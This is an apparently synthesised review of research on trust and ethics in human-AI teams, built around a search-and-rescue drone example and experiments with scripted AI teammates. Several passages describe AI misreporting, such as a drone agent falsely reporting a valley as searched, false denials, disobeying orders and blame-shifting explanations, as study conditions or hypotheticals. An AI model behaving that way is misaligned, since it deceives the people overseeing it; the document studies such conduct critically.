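# Design Guidelines for Trustworthy and Ethical AI Teammates in Human-Autonomy Teams

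## What makes an AI system a teammate, and what trust and ethics mean in a team

A human-autonomy team consists of at least one person and at least one AI agent who work interdependently towards a shared goal. Researchers call the agent an AI teammate, or an autonomous teammate, when it has a distinct role in the team and can act in that role without step-by-step instruction. Psychologists, engineers and computer scientists have studied such teams in flying, military operations, healthcare and disaster response, and companies now put AI agents into the group chats and shared documents of office teams. People who build or deploy an AI teammate need guidance on how it should behave. A design guideline is a rule general enough to cover many systems, for example that the agent should warn its teammates before it changes a plan. A design requirement applies the guideline to one system, in terms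 specific enough to test.

*What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviews literature that includes a team of two people and an AI agent who take reconnaissance photographs from the air. Suppose such a team is using a drone to look for a missing hiker. The two people are a navigator, who decides which areas to search and in what order, and a photographer, who operates the camera and judges the pictures. The agent flies the drone, choosing its height, speed and path between two points, and sends a message when wind or a low battery forces a change. The photographer needs the agent to hold the right height to get a sharp picture, the agent needs the lens setting before it can set the height, and both need the navigator to decide where to search.

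### Teammates, automation and decision aids

Most definitions of a team are based on that mutual dependence. Hughes and Habli grade it on a scale from the psychology of human teams. In pooled work, each member contributes separately. In sequential work, one member has to act before the next can. In reciprocal work, two members go back and forth, and in intensive work, all of them interact as a unit, as the drone crew does when it decides how to photograph a ravine. The same review describes a person and a face-recognition system that control entry to a restricted building. If the system proposes a match and a guard then accepts or refuses it, the system is a decision aid, because a person turns its output into an action. Papers call both this arrangement and the drone crew a human-AI team.

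An AI teammate also differs from automation in having some authority over its own actions. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, describe a pilot who sets an autopilot's heading much as one picks a floor in an elevator. The same pilot would recoil from a dangerous mission in which an autonomous drone replaced a trusted human wingman, although the pilot's life depends on a machine's decisions in both cases. The autopilot does a narrow job that its designers programmed in advance, and the pilot can easily check it. The drone needs some authority because it has to respond to situations that nobody foresaw. Even adaptive automation, which might take over a task when sensors detect an overloaded operator, only triggers a response that somebody set beforehand. Lyons and colleagues concede that the line between automation and autonomy depends on how people perceive the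 system, since both are algorithms underneath.

*Shaping a multidisciplinary understanding of team trust in human-AI teams* (Ulfert, Georganta and colleagues, 2024) adopts an earlier definition that requires an AI teammate to have a "partial or high degree of self-governance" in deciding, adapting and communicating. Because "partial" covers a wide range, the drone agent would qualify even if the navigator had to approve every change of search area, as long as it flew by itself between changes.

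The team label covers very different things. Hughes and Habli sorted the 53 papers in their review into five types of team, and they doubt that findings carry over from one type to another. For *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) read 86 papers in full. They found team or collaboration vocabulary in 14 of 27 studies of one person with one AI and in 20 of 23 studies of groups of human peers. Only 20 of the 86 papers specified who could see the AI's output. In the drone crew, that detail would determine whether the photographer could object to a bad flight path.

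Studies also differ in what plays the AI. In a hidden-human study (also called a Wizard-of-Oz or confederate study), a person secretly plays it. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) lists hidden humans, single-user chatbots and video-game bots as the usual stand-ins in earlier research. A finding from such a study may tell a designer how people react to a behaviour, but it doesn't establish whether a working AI would produce that behaviour.

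### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is a person's attitude that a teammate will help achieve the person's goals when there is uncertainty and something to lose. For example, when the drone disappears behind a ridge, the navigator cannot check what the agent is doing and could lose the aircraft, the daylight or the hiker. This definition goes back to Lee and See (2004), and *Multidisciplinary perspectives on human-AI team trust* (Tielman, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) also starts from it. Trustworthiness is the set of properties of the agent that would make trust in it warranted, such as how it copes with gusts and whether its battery reports are accurate, whether or not anyone trusts it. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the flying to the agent or acting on its warning.

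How much people rely on an agent often differs from how much they trust it. For example, a navigator may leave the flying to an agent that nobody in the crew trusts because the navigator is busy on two radios. Lyons and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Chien and colleagues with a path planner for drones. Participants complied with the planner twice as often once they saw the reason for a new route, but their compliance was no longer correlated with their trust. A designer who counts accepted suggestions is therefore measuring reliance, which may not reflect trust.

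Calibrated trust matches the teammate's actual trustworthiness in each situation. For example, the navigator would trust the agent in still air but watch it closely in a crosswind. People who trust the agent too much use it where it fails, and those who trust it too little don't use it where it would do well. *AI as Teammate or Tool?* (Samu, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a "fluency trap", in which smooth presentation often inflates trust without improving decisions. Tielman and colleagues point out that most research has looked for ways to raise trust, and much less has examined how an agent might lower it when it is too high.

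Calibrating trust may not be enough to improve a team's performance. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes conflicting results on whether it helps, and gives as one reason that calibration does not matter when the person and the machine succeed and fail on the same cases. Suppose the drone agent also screens the pictures, and the agent and the photographer each judge 100 of them and get 80 right. If they fail on the same 20, the crew scores 80 whichever of them it follows. If they fail on different pictures, a crew that always knew whom to follow would get all 100. So a guideline that asks for calibrated trust can improve performance only where the two have different weaknesses, and a designer can check that before building anything to calibrate trust.

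### Trusting the pilot's skill and trusting its word

A common account of what makes a teammate worth trusting comes from management research. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) proposed that people judge another party on ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in a particular domain, so an agent that flies well may still be bad at interpreting photographs. Benevolence is good will towards the person who trusts. Integrity is adherence to principles that person accepts. How far people trust also depends on their own propensity to trust. The paper defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the other party, which is closer to action than Lee and See's "attitude".

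Malle and Ullman, who study trust in robots, divide the ingredients of trust into two classes, as Tielman and colleagues describe in their overview. Performance trust is the belief that the agent is reliable and competent. Moral trust is the belief that it is transparent, respects values and norms, and acts in good faith for the benefit of the person who relies on it. Ability is part of performance trust, while benevolence and integrity are part of moral trust.

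A crew can trust an AI teammate's skill without trusting its honesty, and vice versa. A drone agent might fly well but skip a valley to save battery and report the valley as searched. The crew would still trust its flying but stop trusting its reports. Researchers call this loss of trust an ethical violation, because the agent broke a moral norm. Another agent might wobble in every gust, so that half its pictures are useless, but say so each time. The crew would trust its reports but not its flying. Researchers call this a competence violation, because the agent did its task badly. Trust repair is what the teammate says or does afterwards to regain trust, such as an apology, a denial or an explanation. A better flight controller might repair trust in the agent that wobbled, but not in the one that lied.

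People sometimes lose moral trust in an agent that has done nothing wrong. The National Academies committee, writing about military operations, expects people to distrust AI systems less for performing poorly than for acting on information their human teammates don't have. For example, the drone might turn away from a ridge because another search party has just reported it clear. If the navigator has not seen the report, this looks like desertion. The remedy is to share the report, but a designer who measured only flying skill would not find the problem.

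*Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* (2023), a review from robotics and engineering, gives reasons to doubt that it makes sense to speak of a machine's benevolence. Trust between people rests on shared vulnerability, and a machine has nothing to lose or gain. When engineers replace "vulnerability" with "risk", they get something they can calculate but lose what made the word matter. Yet people do use moral terms when they talk about trust. Ullman and Malle built a questionnaire from the words people use for trustworthiness, and found that "ethical" and "sincere" were separate categories alongside "reliable" and "competent". Tielman and colleagues doubt that "sincere" always fits a machine, but take the result as a sign that people do think of artificial agents in such terms. Both points can hold. Moral trust in an AI teammate exists as an attitude, but what would justify it has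 to lie in the system's observable conduct and in the people who built and deployed it.

### Trust inside a team of three

Most research on trust in AI covers one person and one machine. Ulfert and colleagues argue that people in a team form trust towards individual members, pairs of members and the team as a whole. The drone crew contains three individuals, three pairs and one team. In their account, trust in any of these consists of a belief about how trustworthy it is and a belief about the trust relationship with it. The photographer might rate the agent as an excellent pilot but conclude that the crew as a whole cannot work because the navigator constantly overrides the agent. A questionnaire about the agent alone would not measure the photographer's trust in the crew.

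Trust also runs from the agent to the people. In the literature, artificial trust means an agent's internal estimate of how far it can rely on a teammate. An agent might use this estimate to ask for help from someone who is nearby and idle rather than someone who is far away and busy. Some researchers reject the word "trust" here because they hold that only humans trust. Tielman and colleagues report that people worry about a machine classing them as untrustworthy, and suggest that an agent should err towards trusting the human too much, especially when the decision is a moral one.

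There is little evidence for this picture. Ulfert and colleagues searched psychology and computer-science databases for studies of mutual or team-level trust and found 186 articles, of which four qualified, all from 2018 to 2020. Two of the four were experiments, one measuring a person's trust in another team member and the other a person's trust in the team. The framework is a set of untested propositions, and designers can currently use it mostly as a checklist of relationships that a new agent might disturb. Shi and colleagues add another relationship to consider, since some papers use "trust" to mean confidence in the institution that deploys the system.

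### Three meanings of "ethical"

Suppose the drone's camera picks up what looks like the hiker's jacket, fifty metres inside closed airspace. If being ethical means obeying laws and rules, an ethical agent stays out. Moral norms may require more. At the very least, the agent should tell the crew what the camera has detected so that someone can request an exception, and some people would say that it should go in. Teammates also form their own view of the agent's ethics, and the photographer may well rate an agent that stays out and apologises warmly as more ethical than one that stays out and sends only a position report.

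Official documents separate at least the first two senses. The European guidelines for trustworthy AI, as Tielman and colleagues summarise them, list being lawful, ethical and robust as separate requirements for a system. *Foundational concepts in person-machine teaming* goes further and pairs the ethics of persons with the governance of machines. It argues that designers can constrain what a machine does, but moral judgement should stay with those who can be harmed.

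How a guideline is tested depends on which sense of "ethical" it uses. Flight logs and an airspace map will show whether the agent obeyed the rule. To test whether it acted as moral norms require, somebody first has to decide what they require in the case at hand, and reasonable people will disagree. A questionnaire shows whether teammates see the agent as ethical, but an experiment that uses only a questionnaire has no evidence on whether the agent obeyed the rule or acted as moral norms require.

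Value alignment with the user, which is easy to confuse with all of these concepts, is the degree to which the AI weighs competing considerations as a particular human teammate would. The navigator might risk the drone tonight for a small chance of finding the hiker, while the photographer would keep it safe for tomorrow's search. An agent aligned with one would be misaligned with the other, and being aligned with either would not make it right.

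### The dispute over tools and teammates

Not everyone accepts that designers should make AI teammates. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) traces the disagreement to two computing pioneers, J. C. R. Licklider, who imagined the computer as a colleague, and Douglas Engelbart, who wanted it to augment human abilities. The debate has recently resumed. The *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a set of essays on it, titled *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), and *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how the labels "teammate", "support" and "tool" affect acceptance, begins by observing that adoption of the word "teammate" has outpaced the evidence.

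The case for treating AI systems as tools rather than teammates rests on responsibility. If the drone hits a power line, someone has to answer for it, and the agent cannot. Shneiderman (2026), in *155th NOTE on Human-Centered AI*, argues that only people have goals and intentions, that a computer is "just a tool (or a supertool)", and that the word "agent" has caused misconceptions by raising machines to the level of people. Shneiderman wants visible controls, such as sliders, menus and easily reversible actions, because they remind users of what they can choose and show that the result is theirs. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) lists the metaphors Shneiderman offers in place of the teammate: supertools, remotely operated "tele-bots", "active appliances", such as washing machines, that run by themselves within narrow limits, and control centres from which people oversee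 automated systems.

RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. The driving system failed to identify a person with a bicycle and did not brake, and five years later the human behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment. In Purdue University's *Teammate or tool?* (2026), the psychologist Alexandra Harris-Watson warns that if an AI is called a "teammate", workers may resist it or feel that their organisation is devaluing them.

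The argument for AI teammates starts with situations in which nobody can control the system directly. Once the radio link drops behind the ridge, a panel of sliders does not help the navigator. The navigator needs an agent that can act on the crew's purpose, announces its next actions before it loses contact, and keeps its messages short when the others are overloaded. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue that machines do not get simpler to use as they get smarter, and observe that pilots typically train longer for advanced airliners than for their predecessors. They conclude that AI will reach its potential only with "teaming intelligence", by which they mean an approach to deciding which capabilities to build, rather than politeness added at the end. The information scientist Chirag Shah, replying to Shneiderman, agreed that AI is a tool but thought that "just a tool" understates the stakes because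 AI, unlike a hammer, can change what its users believe they know.

A contributor to *Tools or Teammates?* (2023), an online exchange among human-factors researchers, reports that defenders of the word "teammate" also cite dogs, which serve on search-and-rescue teams without having human minds. The example refutes the claim that a teammate needs a human intellect. It is a weaker reply to the argument from vulnerability, because a dog can get hurt.

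Qadri and colleagues interviewed 17 people in June and July 2026 about an AI agent that more than 20 teams at a large technology company had adopted. (The interviewers did not help build the agent, though some of their co-authors did.) One team gave it a name and female pronouns, while a member of another said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." The developers had instructed the agent to be friendly and sociable. Users readily gave it administrative work, but they were most sharply divided over its sociability and its unrequested feedback on how people talked to each other. This suggests dropping the persona and keeping the role. But the agent also caused trouble by acting on its own initiative, which a tool that waits for commands would not do. It covered documents with comments that treated successive versions as contradictions, and many developers lost time one morning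 dealing with them.

The tool and teammate camps differ less in their guidelines than in their slogans. For the drone, a tool-minded guideline would be that the navigator can see, set and reverse every change of course, and the requirement might be that the aircraft stays on its planned track until the navigator accepts a change. A teammate-minded guideline would be that the agent announces each change and its reason early enough for someone to object, and the requirement might be fifteen seconds' notice. Both rule out an unannounced detour. If the navigator does not answer, the drone holds its track under the first requirement but turns under the second. Which is safer depends on whether a wrong turn or a long wait would do more harm, and that varies from place to place within a single flight.

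Oversight would also change. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) imagines a plant maintenance system that joins the staff meeting as a teammate, justifies its warning and discusses the options. Staff then supervise the system through critical discussion, and the plant has to decide whether it may set the repair date on its own. A control-centre design would instead need audit records and a way for people to intervene.

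The camps agree that humans should have final authority. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* accepts the teammate metaphor provided that humans keep that authority, and Tielman and colleagues report common agreement that a human must always be able to stop the system. Qadri and colleagues recommend a position between the two camps, in which the agent has a code of conduct, a clear place in the hierarchy, and autonomy that it earns gradually. The drone agent would at first wait for the navigator's approval before turning, and might later turn over open country unprompted once it had a good record of such turns. Someone would still have to decide how long that record must be.

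## Team experiments with an AI teammate that errs or acts unethically

Researchers study how people react when an AI teammate fails by making the AI fail on purpose. In the usual design, two volunteers work at computers on a simulated mission with a third teammate they believe is an AI. The mission runs in a synthetic task environment, a simplified version of a real job in which the researchers control what happens and when. At a planned moment, the AI makes a mistake or breaks a moral norm. It then follows a script to apologise, deny the act or explain it, and the participants fill in questionnaires about how much they trust it. Other teams get an AI that behaves well, or one that responds differently to its failure, and the researchers compare the answers.

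In these experiments, a script or a hidden human plays the AI, because a working AI would fail at different times and in different ways, and teams would not be reacting to the same event. The drawback is that the teammate's apology does not reflect any change to the system. Engineers can correct a real system after a failure, but here the script alone determines whether the teammate errs or acts unethically again.

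Researchers can separate the loss of trust from its recovery by giving a questionnaire before the failure, straight after it and again after the apology. A single questionnaire at the end of a mission shows only their combined effect.

Repair messages of the same type can differ in content. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (2022) lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation of the failure, an acknowledgement of responsibility, an offer to put things right, a promise not to do it again and a request for forgiveness. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) defines a denial as rejecting the blame or shifting it to someone else, and an explanation as giving reasons so that both sides understand what happened. The drone agent that skipped a valley and reported it as searched could apologise by saying "I'm sorry, I should have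 told you." "The battery was low" would be an explanation, which doesn't show whether the agent admits fault. "I did search it" would be a denial that repeats the false report.

### Three missions with an unethical teammate

Schelble, Lopez and colleagues (2024, first published online in 2022) applied this design to ethical violations in *Towards Ethical AI*. Forty teams, each with two participants and one autonomous teammate, completed three missions. In each mission the teammate took an ethical or an unethical action, followed by an apology or a denial. The researchers measured trust in the team, the autonomous teammate and the other human, as well as how ethical the teammate seemed and how the team performed.

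Teams with an unethical teammate trusted it and the team as a whole significantly less. They also rated it as much less ethical, so they had noticed the violation. Neither the apology nor the denial effectively restored trust. The teammate's ethics made no difference to the team score, but teams with an unethical teammate had shorter times.

Judged only on scores and times, the unethical teammate would therefore have been preferable. But an unethical act is often a shortcut, and if it was one here, the time saved is a product of the scenario and weak evidence about teamwork. The unchanged score is also hard to interpret, because harm to a bystander lowers a mission score only if the designers chose to count it. Three missions also give people little time to act on their distrust, for example by taking tasks away from the AI or checking everything it reports.

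Both repair messages may have failed partly because the offence was repeated. The teammate took its action in every mission, so people with an unethical teammate heard its response and then saw it offend again. That gave them good reason not to believe a second apology, whatever the offence. *When Robots Say No* (2025), a study of the explanations robots give while refusing requests, cites an experiment by Esterwood and Robert in which repair strategies also failed to restore trust to its original level after several violations in a row. If repetition is enough to make an apology fail, the results from the forty teams don't show that it failed because the offence was unethical.

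The experiment also compared the unethical teammate with one that behaved well, not with one that made errors. It is good evidence that ethical violations damage trust, including trust in the team, but it can't show whether trust is harder to repair after violations than after errors. If the researchers divided the teams evenly between two kinds of conduct and two messages, each combination had ten teams, few enough that the experiment could miss a modest effect of an apology.

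*The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* (Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues, 2023) examines how trust changed from mission to mission. The researchers again teamed two people with an AI played by a confederate, and they divided trust into monitoring, confidence and fear. The AI's unethical actions had a significant effect on nearly all of the trust measures. Trust in the AI also changed over time, returning to its Mission 1 level by Mission 3.

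This seems more hopeful than the forty-team result, but the Mission 1 level is a low baseline because participants answered the questionnaires after each mission, so their first answers already include the reaction to the first unethical act. They may have become used to the teammate without trusting it as much as they would have trusted an honest one.

In the Hawaii study, neither trust in the AI nor trust in the human teammate was significantly related to individual performance. The researchers contrast this with earlier work on competence violations. A fairly simple explanation for the difference is that when an AI does its task badly, its mistakes can lower both the score and people's trust, so the two are correlated even if trust has no effect on performance. An unethical act that doesn't lower the score wouldn't create that correlation. The AI's conduct also had little effect on trust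 in the other human, although people felt less fear, paranoia and scepticism towards that person when the AI behaved ethically.

Questionnaire scores like these reveal little about what people still trusted the AI to do. *Understanding Human-Agent Teaming* (2025) likewise finds plenty of numerical data on trust but little evidence of how people experience its loss and repair. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, Textor and colleagues (2022) ran one study with written scenarios and a second with focus groups. The focus group participants had just done a team task with a simulated AI that committed ethical violations and then apologised or denied them. They thought worse of the AI and trusted it less, and neither the apology nor the denial repaired the damage, but they felt that it could still be trusted to perform tasks.

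That fits the distinction between performance trust and moral trust. If one crew only stopped believing the agent's reports and another grounded the drone, a questionnaire with one overall trust score could show the same fall for both, although they would need different remedies. Focus groups are poor at measuring how common a view is, because people hear each other's answers, but they are well suited to finding distinctions like this.

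These three papers agree, but they are better treated as one line of evidence from one group of researchers than as three independent confirmations. Schelble, Lopez and McNeese co-wrote both the forty-team study and the Hawaii study, and Textor co-wrote the forty-team study. Both experiments used two people, one AI and three missions in a synthetic task environment, and the focus groups discussed the same two repair messages that the forty teams received. The studies probably share a testbed and may share some participants.

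### Apologies after errors

Apologies have worked better when the machine has simply made a mistake. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026), a study of robots that fail repeatedly, reviews this work and lists an explanation combined with an apology among the most effective ways to repair trust. It cites LeMasurier and colleagues, who found that explanations restored trust and that detailed, specific ones worked better than generic acknowledgements. In another experiment it cites, users trusted a robot more when it tried to fix the problem, even imperfectly, than when it did nothing.

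Findings on trust repair are still mixed. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* lists possible reasons, including the timing of the repair message, how many violations occur, their type and severity, how human-like the robot is, and people's attitudes. With so many possible reasons, researchers can explain almost any pair of contradictory findings after the fact. Designers would learn more from an experiment that varied two of these factors together than from another test of whether apologies work.

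An explanation can restore trust without being one a designer should want. *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation experiment by Bai and Chen in which the most effective explanation blamed external factors and the least effective blamed a lack of integrity. An agent should blame the wind if it really did push the drone off course, but if the agent had ignored the wind warning, the same explanation would restore trust the agent had not earned.

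Communication errors need separate attention because an agent may make them even while doing its own task well. *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an experiment that compared human-human teams with human-AI teams, and incomplete messages with ambiguous ones. Ambiguity significantly damaged trust and collaboration in the human-AI teams. The paper attributes this mainly to the AI's limited expressiveness and lack of transparency. In the drone crew, a message such as "conditions marginal ahead" might do more damage than its author expects, because the navigator has no tone of voice or facial expression to clarify it.

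### A friendly manner and an unreliable record

An AI teammate's friendliness might soften the effect of its errors, and it might also hide them. Bailey (2025) tested this in *Human or Machine?*, a University of Glasgow doctoral thesis, with 44 participants, 11 in each of four conditions. Each participant led a team of three and had 90 seconds to name the continent, country and city or state shown in a Google Earth screenshot. A human teammate and an AI each proposed an answer that Bailey had written beforehand. The AI was right 90% of the time in two conditions and 60% in the other two. One version of the AI was called Pixie, wrote warmly and expressed enthusiasm about being a teammate, while the other only stated its answer. Participants did 30 of these tasks and learned the correct location after each one.

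Participants also rated who had influenced them on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the AI). The plain AI scored about 77 when it was reliable and 62 when it was not. Pixie scored about 69 when reliable and 65 when unreliable, a difference that was not significant. Participants therefore adjusted to the plain AI's reliability but hardly at all to Pixie's.

Bailey found that a warm manner made people less sensitive to the AI's reliability, in a task where this did little harm to their performance. The human teammate was right only 30% of the time and usually disagreed with the AI, so even the unreliable AI was the better one to follow. Participants with the unreliable Pixie got 54% of the locations right, against 46% for those with the unreliable plain AI, and this difference was not significant either. The thesis treats the finding as a warning that human-like cues can lead people to trust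 an unreliable AI too much, which is a broader claim than these results support. The same insensitivity could hurt performance a great deal where the human teammate is usually right.

*From testbeds to high-stakes work* (2026), a review of research on human-AI teams, recommends avoiding social cues that raise people's expectations, because higher expectations make errors more disappointing. Bailey's experiment supports the same advice for a different reason, which is that Pixie's mistakes seem to have changed people's behaviour too little. But with 11 people per condition, the experiment is weak evidence for a general rule about personas, and Bailey's experiments did not test the effect of an apology.

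### The same harm, by error or by choice

To find out whether trust is harder to repair after an ethical violation than after an error, researchers have to keep the harm equal, or they may compare a small mistake with a grave wrong. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, kept the harm equal by using the same accident in both conditions and changing the partner's account of it.

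The 44 participants, mostly Dutch undergraduates, played scouts in a military simulation that resembled a first-person shooter game. The researchers told them to inspect an area for enemy troops as thoroughly and quickly as possible. A partner led the way and gave spoken directions around hidden explosives. The partner was a four-legged robot for half the participants and a soldier for the other half. An experimenter in the next room controlled the partner in both cases. Shortly after the second direction, an explosion went off a few metres ahead, which startled the participants but did no harm.

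The partner then explained what had happened. In one mission it said "I failed to advise you correctly" and blamed a sensor that was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other it said it had advised the quickest route because "we were losing time". Both explanations acknowledged the danger to the participant. Each participant heard both, in varied order. Participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity before the explosion, after it and after the explanation. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were as follows.

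| Explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner admitted an error, its perceived benevolence and integrity returned almost to their initial levels, and its perceived ability partly recovered. Kox and colleagues had not expected ability to recover, because the partner had just said that it was bad at detecting explosives. When the partner said that it had made a choice, perceived ability recovered somewhat, integrity did not change and benevolence fell further. The pattern was the same for the robot and the soldier.

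This is the best evidence that trust is harder to repair after a harm the partner chose than after one it caused by mistake, but the comparison has problems. The partner admitted a failure when it explained the error but not when it explained the choice. Kox and colleagues think this admission may have turned the explanation into an apology. They cite earlier findings that an explanation combined with an expression of regret can repair trust significantly, and Kox's group had studied that combination in 2021. No participant heard the partner say that it had chosen the fast route and that this had been wrong. Some participants also blamed the sensor instead of the partner, which made the error easy to forgive.

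Whether the choice was an ethical violation is also debatable. The partner put speed above the participant's safety, but speed was part of the mission's instructions. Kox and colleagues concede that the case does not fit neatly into the existing categories, but defend it as more realistic than the selfish robots of earlier experiments. Such well-meant trade-offs are probably common in practice, but they are quite different from lying about a searched valley. Participants liked the partner less after the choice explanation, but their willingness to take it on another mission did not differ significantly.

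In *I Don't Believe You*, Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019) used a broken promise instead. Eighty-two people played a ten-round shooting game against a small humanoid robot that followed a program. The robot promised not to use a power-up that would immobilise the player's spaceship, then used it in the third round. It either exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button or shouted "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied what it had done.

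At their next opportunity, 45% of the players who had heard the triumphant version immobilised the robot in return, compared with 21% of those who had heard about the wrong button. The figure was 60% where the robot had first celebrated and then denied everything. The difference between the two versions disappeared in later rounds. Among players who had received an apology, average trust at the end of the game was lower when the harm had looked deliberate (2.9 out of 7) than when the robot had claimed a mistake (3.5). But the robot was an opponent rather than a teammate, and Sebo and colleagues measured trust only once, so they cannot tell whether trust fell further after the seemingly deliberate harm or recovered less after the apology.

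Evidence on denials is mixed. Kim and colleagues (2004) found that job candidates did better to apologise for incompetence but to deny dishonesty. Sebo and colleagues built on this research and found a similar pattern in trust ratings of a robot, although the advantage of denying a deliberate act was not significant. Kox and colleagues report that other studies with robots have found the opposite. This conflict matters less for design because Kim and colleagues also found that a denial leaves less trust than an apology once people learn that it was false. An AI teammate usually leaves logs that could expose a false denial, so such a denial is risky even if the designer has no objection to deceiving the crew.

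*Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions* (Alarcon, 2021) reports a result that seems to contradict the findings above. In studies at the US Air Force Research Laboratory, violations of ability had much stronger effects than violations of benevolence or integrity. Robots also lost more trustworthiness than human partners did, but only when people could attribute the fault to a specific quality.

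Separating the initial fall in trust from its recovery resolves much of the contradiction. Alarcon's result concerns the fall. In the experiment by Kox and colleagues, too, ratings of the partner's ability fell furthest after the explosion, by an average of 1.8 points, compared with 0.8 for benevolence and 0.9 for integrity. Participants did not yet know why the explosion had happened. Trust in the partner's morals suffered later, when the partner said it had taken the risk knowingly. An error may therefore reduce trust in an AI teammate more at first, while trust lost through deliberate harm is harder to regain.

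It is plausible that ethical violations are harder to repair than errors, but the evidence is indirect. Kox and colleagues and Sebo and colleagues held the harm constant, but both studied one person with one partner. Schelble and colleagues studied teams, but had no teammate that simply made errors. Comparing their results with other laboratories' studies of apologies for errors also means comparing different tasks, harms and numbers of offences. The missing experiment would give teams of two people and an AI the same loss in every condition, caused by an error in some teams and a moral wrong in others, with the same apology afterwards and no second offence.

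Designers also may not always have good reason to repair trust. Kox and colleagues point out that a fall in trust can be a useful response to how a partner behaves. If a scout learns that the robot will put speed above safety, and the robot's priorities stay the same, an apology that restored the scout's trust would leave the scout worse informed. Repair makes sense when people trust the system less than it deserves, for example because engineers have since changed the rule that caused the harm.

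### Apologies from language models

*Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compared rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots. Users generally preferred explanatory apologies, but they disagreed about what was appropriate after a hallucination, when the model had made something up. The setting was simpler than a team, with a user pointing out a chatbot's mistake and the chatbot giving one scripted apology. The experiment measured preferences, and people may prefer an apology without relying on the chatbot again. It also had no condition without an apology, so it cannot show whether apologizing is better than only correcting the mistake.

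*AI Apology* (2024), a critical review, found that recovering trust is the most common aim in research on AI apologies, and that researchers measure the outcome in very different ways. These differences make it risky to apply results from a customer-service chatbot to an AI teammate, where the person who receives the apology must keep working with the system.

*From Apology to Action* (2026) studies the agent that apologises rather than the recipient. It puts language-model agents in strategic games in which each side can cooperate or defect, and examines whether an agent that apologises then behaves as its apology implies. It compares the agent's stated reason for apologising with its next choice, and leaves aside whether a model can be sincere "internally". The same test would work on an AI teammate. In the drone crew, someone could count how often the agent apologised for an unannounced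 detour and then made another.

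## Scenario experiments on ethical conduct, explanations and shared values

A scenario experiment takes far fewer resources than a team experiment. People read about a case, or play through it on a screen, and then rate the AI in it. One group might read that the drone agent skipped a valley and reported it as searched, while another reads that it skipped the valley and said so. The texts are otherwise identical, so if the ratings differ by more than chance would explain, the false report is the cause. Each participant needs only minutes, so researchers can compare several kinds of misconduct in one study.

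Scenario experiments isolate causes well but show little about how people behave under a heavy workload. Participants who read a scenario don't have to answer a radio while they read or finish a search with the agent afterwards. The text also points out misconduct that a busy navigator might never notice. A low rating shows that people disapprove of an act once they know about it, but not that they would take the controls away from the agent.

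### Moral judgement and reliance

In the first study of *Exploring the Relationship Between Ethics and Trust in Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming*, Textor and colleagues had participants read written scenarios in which an AI teammate recommended actions that either violated or respected a set of ethical principles. Violations lowered participants' trust in the teammate and made it seem less ethical. Which principle the teammate violated affected how ethical it seemed, but not how much participants trusted it.

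People apparently judge some violations to be more serious than others, but trust the AI less after any of them. Perhaps they take any violation as a sign that the AI will break norms, and this matters more for trust than which norm it broke. If so, designers can't assume that violating some principles would do little harm to trust. But failing to find a difference between violations doesn't show that there is none, and the AI in these scenarios only made recommendations, which a person could still refuse. Photographing a private garden and abandoning an injured hiker might seem more alike when an AI recommends them than when it does them.

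In *Capable but Amoral?*, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022) had participants act as drone operators facing ethical decisions. A human or AI expert either advised them or made the decision. Participants considered the human expert more morally trustworthy and the AI more capable, and they accepted the AI's recommendations and decisions more often. Their reliance matched perceived capability, even though the decisions were ethical. This is worrying because it suggests that moral doubts about an AI may not stop people from deferring to it.

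However, these participants answered before ChatGPT existed, and beliefs about what AI can do go out of date quickly. In a later experiment on ethically hard decisions, Schelble and colleagues (2026) found that people held the opposite belief, that AI advisers performed worse than human ones.

The gap between trust and reliance also appears at lower stakes. In *The Effects of Unethical AI Advice on Decision-Making and Advisor Evaluations*, Feng (2026) used a workplace decision task in which some advisers gave riskier unethical advice than others. Riskier advisers reduced trust but also led people to make riskier decisions. Both effects were replicated in a later study with a more representative sample. People can therefore trust an adviser less and still be influenced by its advice, so a trust questionnaire alone would not detect the harm.

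### When an explanation helps

In *I Know This Looks Bad, But I Can Explain*, Zhang, Flathmann and colleagues (2024) tested whether an AI teammate can keep people's trust by explaining itself. In an online experiment, 156 people judged human and AI teammates with and without explanations. An explanation increased trust in the AI when it had disobeyed an order, but reduced trust when it had lied.

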